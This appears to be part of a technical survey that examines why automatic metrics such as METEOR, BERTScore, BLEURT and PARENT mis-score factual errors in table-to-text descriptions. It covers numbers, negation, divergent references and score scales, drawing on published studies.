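Accuracy fell as the numbers gained significant figures, from an average of 56% for single digits to 51% for numbers like 8.67 and 50% for four-digit numbers. This is a problem for tables of scientific results. Deng and colleagues partly attribute the errors to tokenisers, which can split "1,100" into "1", "," and "100". Writing numbers out in words helped most models slightly, but accuracy stayed low, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

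Context also affected the embeddings. Putting each number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding made the embeddings of neighbouring numbers almost identical, far more similar than when the numbers were embedded alone.

These results apply only loosely to BERTScore. Deng and colleagues compared one embedding per sentence, whereas BERTScore compares tokens. Deciding whether 20 is over 15 is also harder than telling 20 from 5. Still, RoBERTa, the model family that BERTScore uses for English by default, scored between 47% and 53% in every number format.

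A wrong number can even raise BERTScore. In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" increased the score by 0.28%. The example came from a search for harmful changes that BERTScore does not penalise, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

### Negation and reversed comparisons

Adding "not" lowers a METEOR score even less than replacing a word does. If a candidate copies a 116-word reference but changes "is significant" to "is not significant", every reference word still has a match. Recall stays at 1, precision drops to 116/117, and the score is 0.999 because the 2005 formula weights recall much more heavily than precision. Replacing "more" with "fewer" lowers both precision and recall, so the score falls about ten times as much, but still only by about 1%.

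Embeddings are of limited help because language models learn them from context, and "more" and "fewer" appear in the same kinds of sentences. BERT is also known to handle "not" poorly. In earlier work that Anschütz and colleagues review, it filled a gap in a sentence with the same category word whether or not the sentence contained a negation.

Deng and colleagues report a related pattern for comparisons, with their models markedly better at questions asking for a value above a threshold than for one below it. A model that mostly chose the larger number and gave little weight to the direction word would produce that result.

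BLEURT ought to do better, since it was trained partly to predict whether one text contradicts another. It lowers the score more for a negation than for a wrong number, but a negated sentence can still score fairly high. In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20 gives 0.67 to a reworded and negated version of the reference.

NegBLEURT is a very small version of BLEURT, fine-tuned to give negated sentences lower scores. Its training data combined human ratings of translations with 68,780 sentence pairs. Half of the pairs matched a sentence with its negation and were labelled 0, and the other half matched the same sentences with generated paraphrases and were labelled 1. NegBLEURT's score drops by 0.93 on average when a sentence is negated.

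Its scores cover a wider range than BLEURT-20's, so the fairest comparison is with each metric's drop for an unrelated sentence:

| Error | BLEURT-20's drop, as a share of its drop for an unrelated sentence | NegBLEURT's drop, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19% | 57% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 11% | 23% |
| Number replaced | 6% | 5% |

Training on negations helped with negations and to some extent with opposites, but not with numbers. The two metrics also differ in size, so not every difference comes from the new data. Still, it seems that a learned metric needs training on each kind of error. For dropped, repeated and swapped words, NegBLEURT's scores changed about as much as those of the small model it came from, so the gain on negations did not make it less sensitive to these errors.

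### Swapped names

Swapping the two names in the reference "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico" gives "Mexico obtained 1 more gold medal than Canada", which reverses the comparison. All eight words still match, so METEOR's 2005 version penalizes only the word order, because the matched words form three chunks. The score is 0.97, higher than the 0.86 for the candidate that changed "more" to "fewer", although both candidates falsely say that Mexico won more gold medals.

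BERTScore has a similar difficulty. It matches each name to the same name in the other sentence, so the similarity falls only if the name's embedding differs between the two sentences. BLEURT processes the two sentences together and could learn to detect that the roles have changed.

If a candidate instead uses a name that isn't in the reference, such as "Brazil" for "Canada", METEOR at least loses a match. BLEURT-20's average drop of 0.20 for replaced names comes from errors of this kind, so it is little evidence of how much the score drops when two names trade places.

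The difference between reusing words and bringing in new ones shows up clearly in news summaries. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, asked crowd workers to add a single error to a summary of a news article with as small an edit as possible. This gave 889 pairs, 693 with a prescribed type of error and 196 with any error the worker liked. The table shows how often each metric scored the summary with the error lower:

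| Pairs | BERTScore | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed errors | 81.4% | 74.5% | 66.1% |
| Errors of the worker's choice | 82.1% | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Prescribed errors that reuse information from the article | 77.3% | 70.9% | 51.5% |
| Prescribed errors that bring in something new | 85.9% | 81.4% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues compared the texts with the whole article instead of a reference summary, so their percentages do not apply to table descriptions. If they had used a summary as the reference, the unedited version would have matched it exactly and almost every comparison would have been trivial.

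The gap between the last two rows does carry over. False statements about a table usually recombine the table's own names and numbers. In the test of Llama 3.1 8B, every statement mentioned only things in the table, but fewer than half were true. BLEU, which matches words as METEOR does, does barely better than chance on such errors.

Ma and colleagues also mixed the pairs together and measured how often a randomly chosen faithful summary outscores a randomly chosen unfaithful one. For the prescribed errors, this happened 55% of the time with both BERTScore and BLEURT and 51% of the time with BLEU. An error usually lowers a summary's score, but by far less than scores vary from one text to another, so no cut-off would separate true texts from false ones.

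### A false near-copy against a true paraphrase

In most of these tests, the true and false texts share nearly all their wording, but descriptions of the same table by two different systems rarely overlap that much. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) therefore compares the scores that metrics give to a true paraphrase of a reference and to a copy of the reference with one error in it. Across the errors that affect meaning, BLEURT scored the true text higher 80% of the time, BERTScore 61% and BLEU 27%.

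In one example, the reference gives the annual death toll from indoor air pollution as 1.3 million. BLEURT scored a version with the wrong number, "6.9 million", higher (0.767) than one with the correct number written as "one point three million" (0.682). Sai and colleagues had also found that BLEURT penalizes numbers written as words more than BERTScore does.

Chen and Eger report figures far below DEMETR's 98% and 99% because they deliberately chose the hardest comparison, in which the false text stays as close as possible to the reference and the true text differs more from it. When they put both a wrong number and a negation into the false text, instead of a single error, average accuracy rose by 28 percentage points.

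Some of the paraphrases are clumsier than anything a good system would write, but the situation is realistic for tables. One system may imitate the references' phrasing and get a number wrong, while another gets the number right in its own words.

The same study shows that a comparison with the reference can catch most of these errors. Chen and Eger also scored the texts with models trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, and these gave the true paraphrase the higher score 92% of the time. On ordinary translations, they did worse than the usual metrics. Their average correlation with human ratings of single sentences was about 0.45, compared with 0.62 for BERTScore and 0.71 for BLEURT.

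## Why correct statements missing from the reference lose points

A true statement can lose points because the reference does not contain it. For the earlier reference "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", the candidate "Colombia has 4 medals in total" is also true of the medal table. Under METEOR's 2005 formulas, it scores 0 with exact matches only, and 0.06 if "medals" can match "medal". The false candidate with "1 fewer" scored 0.86.

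SciGen's annotators would label the sentence about Colombia "extra" and count it as correct. METEOR has no such category. If a candidate copies the reference and adds "and Colombia has 4 medals in total", its score falls from almost 1 to 0.92. The score is also 0.92 if the addition falsely gives Colombia 5 medals.

A true candidate can differ from the reference for three reasons:

- **Different wording.** The candidate states the same fact in other words, such as "Mexico won one gold medal fewer than Canada".
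- **A different choice of facts.** The candidate reports something else that the table supports, such as Colombia's total.
- **A divergent reference.** The reference contains information that the table lacks. If it read "Canada, coached by a former champion, obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", no faithful candidate could match all of it.

A better comparison of texts can solve only the wording problem.

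### Different wording

The FeTaQA dataset, in which systems answer questions about tables in full sentences, provides evidence of how wording affects scores. The question largely determines which fact to report, so when a correct answer scores low, it is mostly because of its wording.

In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced TABALIGN, a table reasoning system, and checked 185 of its FeTaQA answers. They gave a language model, GPT-5-nano, the question, part of the table, the reference and the answer, and asked whether the answer was factually correct. The model rated 125 answers correct and 34 incorrect, and gave no verdict on 26. Of the 185 answers, 81 (43.8%) were rated correct but had a BLEU score below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

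Paraphrase explains only part of this. Many of the answers were fragments instead of sentences, and BLEU penalizes short texts heavily. For their main results, Kwok and colleagues had a language model rewrite the fragments as full sentences without seeing the reference. BLEU was then 0.33, compared with an average of 0.09 in the check. The two figures cover different sets of answers, but the gap suggests form accounts for much of the loss. The researchers also report no human check of the judge's verdicts, which they present as a supplement to BLEU.

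BERTScore should handle paraphrases better, but it also works poorly when the answer and the reference differ greatly in form. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) compared 175 correct and 175 incorrect answers with reference answers that were exact values or short snippets. Neither BERTScore nor BLEU could distinguish the two groups, because their scores overlapped too much. This study also tested question answering, whereas descriptions of tables usually have references closer to their own length.

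### A different choice of facts

The larger the table, the less likely two writers are to report the same facts. In ToTTo, the median table has 87 cells, and the median reference uses three. A system that chose its own three cells would rarely pick the same ones. Parikh and colleagues avoid most of this problem by telling the system which cells to describe.

That makes scores easier to interpret, but it also removes part of the task, because someone who wants a description of a whole results table usually wants the system to decide what matters. For such tasks, a low score may mean that the system chose badly, chose differently but just as well, or got the facts wrong.

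### Divergent references

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, call a reference divergent if it mentions information that is not in the table or omits useful information that is in it. Omissions are a matter of choosing which facts to include, so divergence is a separate problem only because of the added information.

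Their example is a WikiBio infobox about the musician Michael Dahlquist. It gives his dates and places of birth and death, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument, but no band. The reference calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", which is true but impossible to learn from the infobox. Three candidates all give his name and dates correctly and say that he "was a drummer", but they end differently:

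| Ending after "was a drummer" | Faithful? | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| (none) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The METEOR column uses the 2005 formulas with exact matches and no punctuation. The other scores are from Dhingra and colleagues, whose own metric, PARENT, is the only one of the four that ranks the candidate with the invented band last and the most informative true candidate first.

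The reference's extra information distorts the ranking here because it lowers the false candidate's score less than the other candidate's. Silkworm isn't in the table, so no system could get the name from it, but a candidate with an invented band still matches "in", "the" and "band". That candidate matches 14 of the reference's 16 words, while the one that gives his birthplace matches 12.

Divergence is common in WikiBio. Dhingra and colleagues had three crowd workers check each reference against its infobox. For 62% of the references, a majority found information that was not in the infobox. The exact figure is uncertain because the workers often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

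Other datasets have the same problem. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) found that about 40% of the content in RotoWire's basketball game summaries could not be mapped directly to the statistics paired with them. Systems trained on such references also learn to write things their input does not support.

One solution is to clean the references. ToTTo's annotators cut "After winning the German under-23 100 m title" from a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker because her table lists only international competitions. In about 30% of the collected pairs, the table supported no part of the sentence.

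Overlap with a reference does not measure factual accuracy, even when the reference is clean. Merimi and colleagues used ToTTo's cleaned references and still saw LLaDA's BLEU score rise while its entailment score fell.

### How PARENT uses the table

The other solution is to include the table in the score. PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) does this in five steps, comparing the candidate with both the reference and the table.

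1. **Estimate whether the table supports an n-gram.** In the simpler version of PARENT, the estimate for an n-gram g is

   w(g) = words of g that appear in the table / words in g

   The table's words include its headings. For the infobox above, "drummer from Seattle" gets 2/3, because "from" is missing.

2. **Compute entailed precision.** An n-gram in the candidate earns 1 if it also occurs in the reference, and w(g) if it does not. For n-grams of length n,

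   Eₚⁿ = total credit / number of n-grams in the candidate

A repeated n-gram counts as a full 1 only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Eₚ is the geometric mean of the values for n = 1 to 4.

3. **Compute recall against the reference.** Each n-gram in the reference has the weight w(g):

   Eᵣⁿ(R) = total weight of the reference n-grams found in the candidate / total weight of all reference n-grams

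"Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so leaving it out does not lower the score for single words. Eᵣ(R) is again the geometric mean for n = 1 to 4.

4. **Compute recall against the table.** For each of the table's K values, find the longest sequence of its words that occurs in the same order in the candidate, with gaps allowed. Divide its length by the number of words in the value, and average:

   Eᵣ(T) = (1/K) Σₖ (matched words in value k / words in value k)

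5. **Combine the parts.**

   Eᵣ = Eᵣ(R)^(1−λ) × Eᵣ(T)^λ

   PARENT = 2EₚEᵣ / (Eₚ + Eᵣ)

The parameter λ sets the table's weight in recall. By default, 1 − λ equals the reference's own recall against the table, so a reference that covers little of the table gets little weight. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6. PARENT replaces zeros with 0.00001 because a single zero would make a geometric mean zero.

For single words, the three Dahlquist candidates have these values:

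| Ending | Precision | Recall against the reference | Recall against the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful Dead | 14/17 = 0.82 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.50 |
| (none) | 11/11 = 1.00 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Seattle, Washington | 13/14 = 0.93 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0.57 |

"California", "Grateful" and "Dead" get no credit, while "Washington" gets full credit although it is not in the reference. Only ten of the reference's 16 words are in the infobox and count towards recall. Those ten do not include "in", "the" or "band", so inventing a band no longer improves recall for single words.

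A second way to estimate w(g) is to calculate from training data how likely a word is to appear in a description when a given word appears in the table. This lets "drums" in a table support "drummer" in a text.

### How well PARENT agrees with people

Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on 16 models that wrote descriptions of 1,100 WikiBio infoboxes. Around 500 crowd workers made 8,800 choices between two texts, considering how natural, faithful and informative each was. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each model and calculated its Pearson correlation with each metric. They did this once for four very different systems, and once for 13 versions of the best one, which differed only in their settings:

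| Metric | Four systems | 13 versions of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BLEU with the table's values as extra references | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Facts extracted from the text and compared with the table | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, co-occurrence version | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, word-overlap version | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A developer who chose settings by ROUGE would tend to pick the versions that people liked less, and METEOR would not help with the choice. The study did not include BERTScore or BLEURT. The first column is based on only four systems, so the second is better evidence. In the second column, PARENT did no better than comparing extracted facts with the table, but it has the practical advantage of not needing a trained extraction model.

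The crowd workers also compared the models' texts with the references, and they preferred the best system's texts. On the scale that the researchers derived from these choices, that system scored 0.40 and the references 0.20. A metric that uses the reference as the ideal answer therefore judges that system's output against texts that people liked less.

Divergence explains only part of BLEU's failures, because a metric can also fail when the references are true but short. When Dhingra and colleagues kept only the references that the table fully supported, BLEU's correlation with human judgments for the 13 versions was at its worst. These references left out much of the infobox, and BLEU gave lower scores to systems that included more of it, although people did not.

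PARENT's recall against the table corrects for this. Without that recall, the average of PARENT's two correlations fell from 0.84 to 0.33. Without w(g), the average fell to 0.17. So the high correlations partly reflect a preference for informative texts and don't directly measure how well PARENT detects false ones.

The results were much weaker for single texts. When a worker chose between two descriptions of the same infobox, PARENT matched the choice about 60% of the time and BLEU 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement is noise in the human choices.

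PARENT also did well on WebNLG, whose references people wrote from the data. Across nine systems, the co-occurrence version had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings of meaning, compared with 0.78 for BLEU. (METEOR's reported figure is 0.58, but its whole row is identical to ROUGE's, which looks like a copying error.)

### Finding words in a table does not verify a comparison

PARENT suits WikiBio because most sentences there repeat what is in the infobox. The medal table is a harder test. In the original version by Chen and colleagues, the headings are "Gold Medal", "Silver Medal" and "Bronze Medal", and there is a further column for sports, which makes 15 cells below the headings. If each cell counts as one value and the reference is "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", the word-overlap version gives:

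| Candidate | True? | Eₚ | Eᵣ(R) | Eᵣ(T) | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| "Canada obtained 1 fewer gold medal than Mexico" | No | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| "Mexico won one gold medal fewer than Canada" | Yes | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The false sentence scores far above the true paraphrase, and the gap is wider than with METEOR (0.86 and 0.47). The paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so the geometric mean pulls its recall almost to zero. This is especially likely to happen with short sentences.

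The table does not help expose the error. Neither "more" nor "fewer" appears in it, so w(g) is the same for both. When single words are counted, "more" has a weight of 0, so replacing it does not lower recall. PARENT does find the "1" in the table, but as the number of Canada's silver medals, Mexico's bronze medals and Colombia's gold medals. The difference in gold medals is 3 minus 2, and the sentence mentions neither number.

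Removing the reference does not help. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a variant, PARENT-T, that compares the candidate with the table alone. PARENT-T would still give "1 more" and "1 fewer" the same score. Word overlap can also favour a false statement over a true one. Three of the five words in the false statement "Colombia has 3 gold medals" are in the table, but only one of the six words in the true statement "Colombia has 4 medals in total" is.

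Dhingra and colleagues say that complex inferences would need a more sophisticated estimate of w(g), which they left for others to develop. The co-occurrence version would not be enough, because it learns which words tend to appear together and cannot determine whether 3 is more than 2. Later measures try to verify the comparison or arithmetic directly.

Table descriptions often need this kind of inference. Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2022), in *TaTa*, collected tables and descriptions from health surveys, mostly in African countries. Over 75% of the sentences that the tables supported required reasoning over several cells. The researchers measured how well various metrics predicted whether people found a sentence both understandable and fully supported by its table:

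| Metric | What it compares the candidate with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | References | 0.12 |
| chrF, which counts shared runs of characters | References | 0.16 |
| Word overlap with the table (F1) | Table | 0.05 |
| STATA, a model trained on human ratings | Table | 0.66 |

Each test table had at least three references, and BLEURT-20 and chrF used the best-matching one, so a few extra references were not enough to solve the problem. Gehrmann and colleagues could not calculate PARENT's correlation for single sentences, but they found PARENT similarly poor at ranking whole systems.

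STATA had an advantage because it was trained on ratings of the same kind of text. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, trained a version from a different base model, and that version still reached a correlation of 0.59. When Gehrmann and colleagues gave STATA the references as well as the table, its correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

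## Why the values are low or bunched together

On SciGen, METEOR scores are low even for the best systems, BERTScores are high even for nonsense, and BLEURT scores are all negative. Moosavi and colleagues tested three language models (BART-large, T5-base and T5-large), first without any training on SciGen and then after fine-tuning on training sets of three sizes. The average scores on the two parts of the test set fell in these ranges:

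| Metric | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.04 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| BLEURT | −1.31 to −1.23 | −1.13 to −0.66 |

The researchers call the output before fine-tuning "non-sensible", yet its BERTScore is never below 0.74.

They also describe the value range of every metric except BERTScore as very low, which could mean several things. METEOR scores are low, with the best system getting 0.23 out of a maximum of 1. BERTScore values are high but close together, with all the fine-tuned systems within 0.06 of one another. BLEURT's numbers have no fixed meaning, so a reader can't tell from −0.66 alone whether a description is good or bad.

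### METEOR's low level

A short candidate can't get a high METEOR score against a long reference. Suppose that a candidate has 15 words and the reference has 116, the SciGen average, and that every word of the candidate matches in the right order. Precision is 1, but recall is only 15/116 = 0.13. The 2005 formula then gives

10 × 1 × 0.129 / (0.129 + 9) ≈ 0.14

The word-order penalty is close to zero, so a 15-word candidate can score at most 0.14, however accurate it is. With the 2014 English settings and equal weight for all words, the limit is about 0.10.

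SciGen's fine-tuned systems wrote much more than 15 words, though. With the smallest training set, T5-large averaged 72 words per description. If all 72 matched, the 2005 score would be 0.65, but T5-large scored 0.16 or less. Most of the loss therefore comes from words that don't match, and only a small part comes from length.

Some of those words belong to false statements, but others may belong to true statements that the reference leaves out. For the table about the coverage technique, Moosavi and colleagues give the example "scores of all systems are higher in SNLI compared to SICK" (SNLI and SICK are test sets). This example gets a METEOR score of 0.06, under the 2005 formulas with exact matches, when compared with the two sentences in the source article that report the effect of coverage. T5-large's output before fine-tuning also scored 0.06.

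METEOR's word-order penalty can lower scores further, depending on the version. A 91-word candidate that shares 40 words with a 116-word reference, in 27 chunks, scores 0.30 with the 2005 formulas and 0.16 with the 2014 English settings. T5-large's descriptions averaged 91 words with the two larger training sets and scored between 0.16 and 0.18. A text can therefore score in that range while sharing over 40% of its words with the reference.

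The choice of reference matters too. Alizade, Kong and Maity (2026), in *SciTables*, tested language models on tables from computer science papers. For 1,000 of the tables, they had GPT-5.3 write a complete summary to replace the paragraph from the paper as the reference. They then scored the same descriptions, written by the open model Aya, against both:

| Metric | Paragraph from the paper | Complete summary |
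|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.845 | 0.857 |
| BLEU | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| METEOR | 0.207 | 0.173 |

The paper's text reports an improvement on every automatic metric, but the METEOR score fell. This is probably because the complete reference summaries are longer, so the same candidate contains a smaller share of their words.

METEOR scores also depend heavily on table size. In the main test by Alizade and colleagues, five models averaged 0.20 to 0.25 on tables under 500 tokens and 0.07 to 0.09 on those over 2,000. METEOR averages from two different datasets are therefore weak evidence of which systems are better.

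### BERTScore's high floor

BERTScore is high even for unrelated texts because the embeddings of unrelated words are already quite similar. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between embeddings of words picked at random from different sentences. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, it was above 0 in every layer that uses context. For GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in most of the lower layers and almost 1 in the last. Ethayarajh describes the embeddings as occupying a narrow cone.

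That study did not include RoBERTa, BERTScore's usual model for English, and Zhang and colleagues say only that the geometry of embeddings may cause the limited range. But BERTScore's matching rule should raise the lowest scores further with any model, because it counts only each token's best match, and a 116-word reference has over a hundred possible matches. Two English texts of that length will also share many function words and punctuation marks.

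To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues measured the floor and built an optional rescaling step around it. They paired random sentences from the web, which had almost no words in common, and took the average BERTScore of the pairs as the baseline b. The rescaled score is

(score − b) / (1 − b)

so that an average random pair gets 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. In the example in the software's documentation, Zhang and colleagues use RoBERTa-large, and an F1 of 0.9593 becomes 0.759. Working backwards, b must be about 0.831:

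(0.9593 − 0.8312) / (1 − 0.8312) ≈ 0.759

Two unrelated sentences thus get about 0.83 on average. Zhang, Kishore and Wu report in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* that scores with this model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, so most of the nominal scale from −1 to 1 is unused.

Rescaling never changes the order of candidates, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. With b = 0.831, scores of 0.87 for a false description and 0.86 for a true one become 0.23 and 0.17. The false one still scores higher, and the gap is about six times as large.

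The baseline depends on the language, the embedding model and the layer, so the value for RoBERTa-large may not apply to SciGen. If it did, the 0.74 for nonsensical output would become −0.54, meaning the output resembles its references much less than random sentences resemble each other. That is possible for badly broken text, but a different embedding model could also explain it, such as SciBERT, the software's default for scientific English. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish the code the software prints for its settings, since a BERTScore is hard to interpret without it.

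Because the scores fall in a narrow range, rounding can hide differences between them. SciGen reports BERTScore to two decimal places, and BART scores 0.84 with all three training sets on both parts of the test set.

### BLEURT's changing scale

BLEURT can output any number, so its scale comes from the WMT ratings it was trained to predict. The WMT organisers usually standardise each rater's scores, so that 0 is the rater's average and below-average translations have negative ratings. A negative BLEURT score is therefore a prediction that people would rate the text below the average translation in the training data. The text could still be a good table description, because there is no reason why an average translation should be the dividing line between good and bad ones.

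Google Research has released several trained versions of BLEURT, called checkpoints, with different scales. BLEURT-20, the checkpoint it has recommended since October 2021, gives scores roughly between 0 and 1, where 0 indicates random output and 1 a perfect text, though some scores fall slightly outside that range.

The new scale probably comes from additional training examples. According to *BLEURT Checkpoints*, a page of the software's documentation, the developers combined about 430,000 rated translations with about 160,000 artificial pairs. In "perfect" pairs, the candidate was a copy of the reference, and in "catastrophic" ones it was a string of random tokens. The developers warn that scores from different checkpoints are not directly comparable, so a text that BLEURT-20 scores at 0.4 is not necessarily better than one that an older checkpoint scores at −0.2.

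SciGen's negative averages suggest that it used an older BLEURT checkpoint. Those checkpoints accepted at most 128 or 512 tokens for the candidate and reference together, and cut off the rest. The one the developers used to recommend had the 128-token limit. A SciGen reference and a candidate of about 100 words would far exceed that limit, and an error in the part that was cut off could not affect the score.

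### What a good description could score

A score of 1 is not a realistic target for any of the three metrics on this task. A better upper mark comes from the way Moosavi and colleagues collected extra training data. They wrote a program that finds the paragraphs in a paper that refer to a table, and compared its output with the passages that the paper's author had marked as describing the same table. They did this before and after filtering out unsuitable paragraphs, such as those that discuss several tables at once:

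| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Tables compared | 950 | 380 |
| Average words in the extracted text | 182 | 123 |
| METEOR | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| BLEURT | −0.34 | −0.13 |

Both texts come from the same article, and in 71% of cases the extracted text contained all of the author's selection. In those cases, the extracted text averaged 113 words and the selection 95. With the 2014 English settings and equal word weights, such a text would score at most 0.74 on METEOR, so an average of 0.70 is close to the maximum. BLEURT's average is negative even for these near-copies.

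These figures also show that the same system can rank very differently on each metric's scale. On the part of the test set from language-processing papers, I compared BART fine-tuned on the smallest training set with two reference points, its output before fine-tuning (0%) and the filtered text (100%). The fine-tuned system scores 19% of the way up on METEOR, 52% on BLEURT and 56% on BERTScore. The comparison is rough because the two reference points come from different sets of tables. But the same descriptions score 0.22 on METEOR and 0.84 on BERTScore, so these scores clearly can't both be read as percentages of quality.

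The upper mark is still too high for an independently written description. The accurate description of the coverage table scored 0.35 on METEOR, 0.86 on BERTScore and −0.57 on BLEURT. The best averages for the fine-tuned systems are 0.23 on METEOR, 0.84 on BERTScore and −0.66 on BLEURT, although human checks found that no system they covered got more than 39% of its statements right. This one example suggests that BERTScore and BLEURT give mostly false descriptions scores close to those of accurate ones, but it can't establish a ceiling.

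### A narrow scale can still rank correctly

Scores in a narrow range can still distinguish true descriptions from false ones. If every true description had a BERTScore of 0.845 and every false one 0.840, the metric would separate them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in a release note for the software. They acknowledge that good and bad examples get very similar scores with RoBERTa, but maintain that the ranking is correct.

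Averaging over many texts can also make small differences reliable. Alizade and colleagues scored five open language models on 8,104 tables. With captions included, the models' average BERTScores were all between 0.840 and 0.848. Scores for individual texts had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so chance would shift an average over that many texts by only about 0.0002, far less than the 0.008 gap between the top and bottom models.

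What matters is whether the order is right. The researchers also had another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, compare the descriptions with the tables and rate their factual accuracy from 0 to 3:

| Model | BERTScore | METEOR | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.848 | 0.193 | 2.43 |
| Aya | 0.846 | 0.198 | 1.84 |
| Gemma | 0.845 | 0.195 | 2.34 |
| Phi | 0.841 | 0.221 | 1.84 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.207 | 2.52 |

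Mistral has the highest accuracy rating but the lowest BERTScore. Phi has the highest METEOR score but shares the lowest accuracy rating with Aya. The judge's ratings are somewhat trustworthy because they had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human ratings of factual accuracy on 200 descriptions. Five models are too few to show how often such reversals happen. The METEOR order also changed when the models wrote without seeing the captions, with Mistral first and Phi second.

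## When incorrect descriptions score above correct ones

Moosavi and colleagues illustrate ranking errors with two descriptions of one results table, from the paper about coverage. The table compares two systems on four test sets, with and without coverage features. Description D1 correctly says that the features improve both systems, and lists the gains. D2 says that they "significantly decrease the performance" of both. Scored against the same reference, the two got:

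| Metric | D1 (correct) | D2 (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 11.65 | 12.18 |
| METEOR | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| MoverScore | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| BLEURT | −0.57 | −0.54 |

MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares embeddings, but it measures how far those of one text would have to move to match those of the other.

METEOR ranked the two descriptions correctly, but the other four metrics did not. The gaps are small, and because BERTScore is rounded to two decimals, its true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02. The researchers constructed this single pair, so it shows that ranking errors happen but not how common they are.

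### Single descriptions

The health-survey tables in TaTa allow a larger test. Gehrmann and colleagues showed raters each sentence with its table, and a single wrong number or label made the sentence fail. The correlation with these judgements was 0.12 for BLEURT-20 and 0.16 for chrF. Haussmann (2025) tested two more metrics and found correlations of 0.12 for BERTScore and 0.22 for FactKB, a model trained to judge whether a summary is faithful to an article. FactKB received the table written out as text.

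These correlations can be converted into the chance that a random good sentence outscores a random bad one. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the sentences are good, that chance is about 57% for a correlation of 0.12, 59% for 0.16 and 63% for 0.22. The same formula gives 89% for STATA, the metric trained on ratings of TaTa sentences, which is close to the 91% that Gehrmann and colleagues measured.

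The missing table explains only part of the poor results. Gehrmann and colleagues also trained a version of STATA that received the references but not the table. Its correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.66 for the version that received only the table, so training on suitable human ratings seems to help a great deal even without the table. The reference-only version may have learned partly to recognise broken sentences, since a sentence also failed if raters could not understand it. Model size mattered too. The table-reading version had a correlation of only 0.21 when it was built on a much smaller model.

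### Whole systems on SciGen

A metric's errors on single descriptions could cancel out when averaged over many. We can check this with SciGen's human evaluation. Moosavi and colleagues fine-tuned BART and T5-large on small, medium and large training sets, had each resulting model describe 58 tables, and labelled the statements in the 348 descriptions. Both models are long out of date, but the metrics' behaviour is still relevant.

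| Model and training set | Correctness | Hallucination | METEOR | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.84 | −0.66 |
| BART, medium | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| BART, large | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.84 | −0.71 |
| T5-large, small | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.81 | −0.95 |
| T5-large, medium | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.77 |
| T5-large, large | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.83 | −0.79 |

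The metric scores are averages over all 492 language-processing tables in the test set, from which the 58 came.

BART's correctness rose from 0.10 to 0.39 when it was trained on the medium training set instead of the small one. METEOR rose by 0.01, BERTScore did not change and BLEURT fell. Recall, the share of the reference's statements that BART reproduced, also rose, from 0.04 to 0.13. The metrics therefore missed most of an improvement that a comparison with the reference should detect.

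The worst ranking error is between BART trained on the small set and T5-large trained on the medium set. Only 10% of BART's statements were correct, compared with 39% of T5-large's, yet BART scored higher on METEOR, BERTScore, BLEURT, BLEU and MoverScore. The gap in correctness is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be almost four times its standard error even if correctness varied as widely as possible between descriptions.

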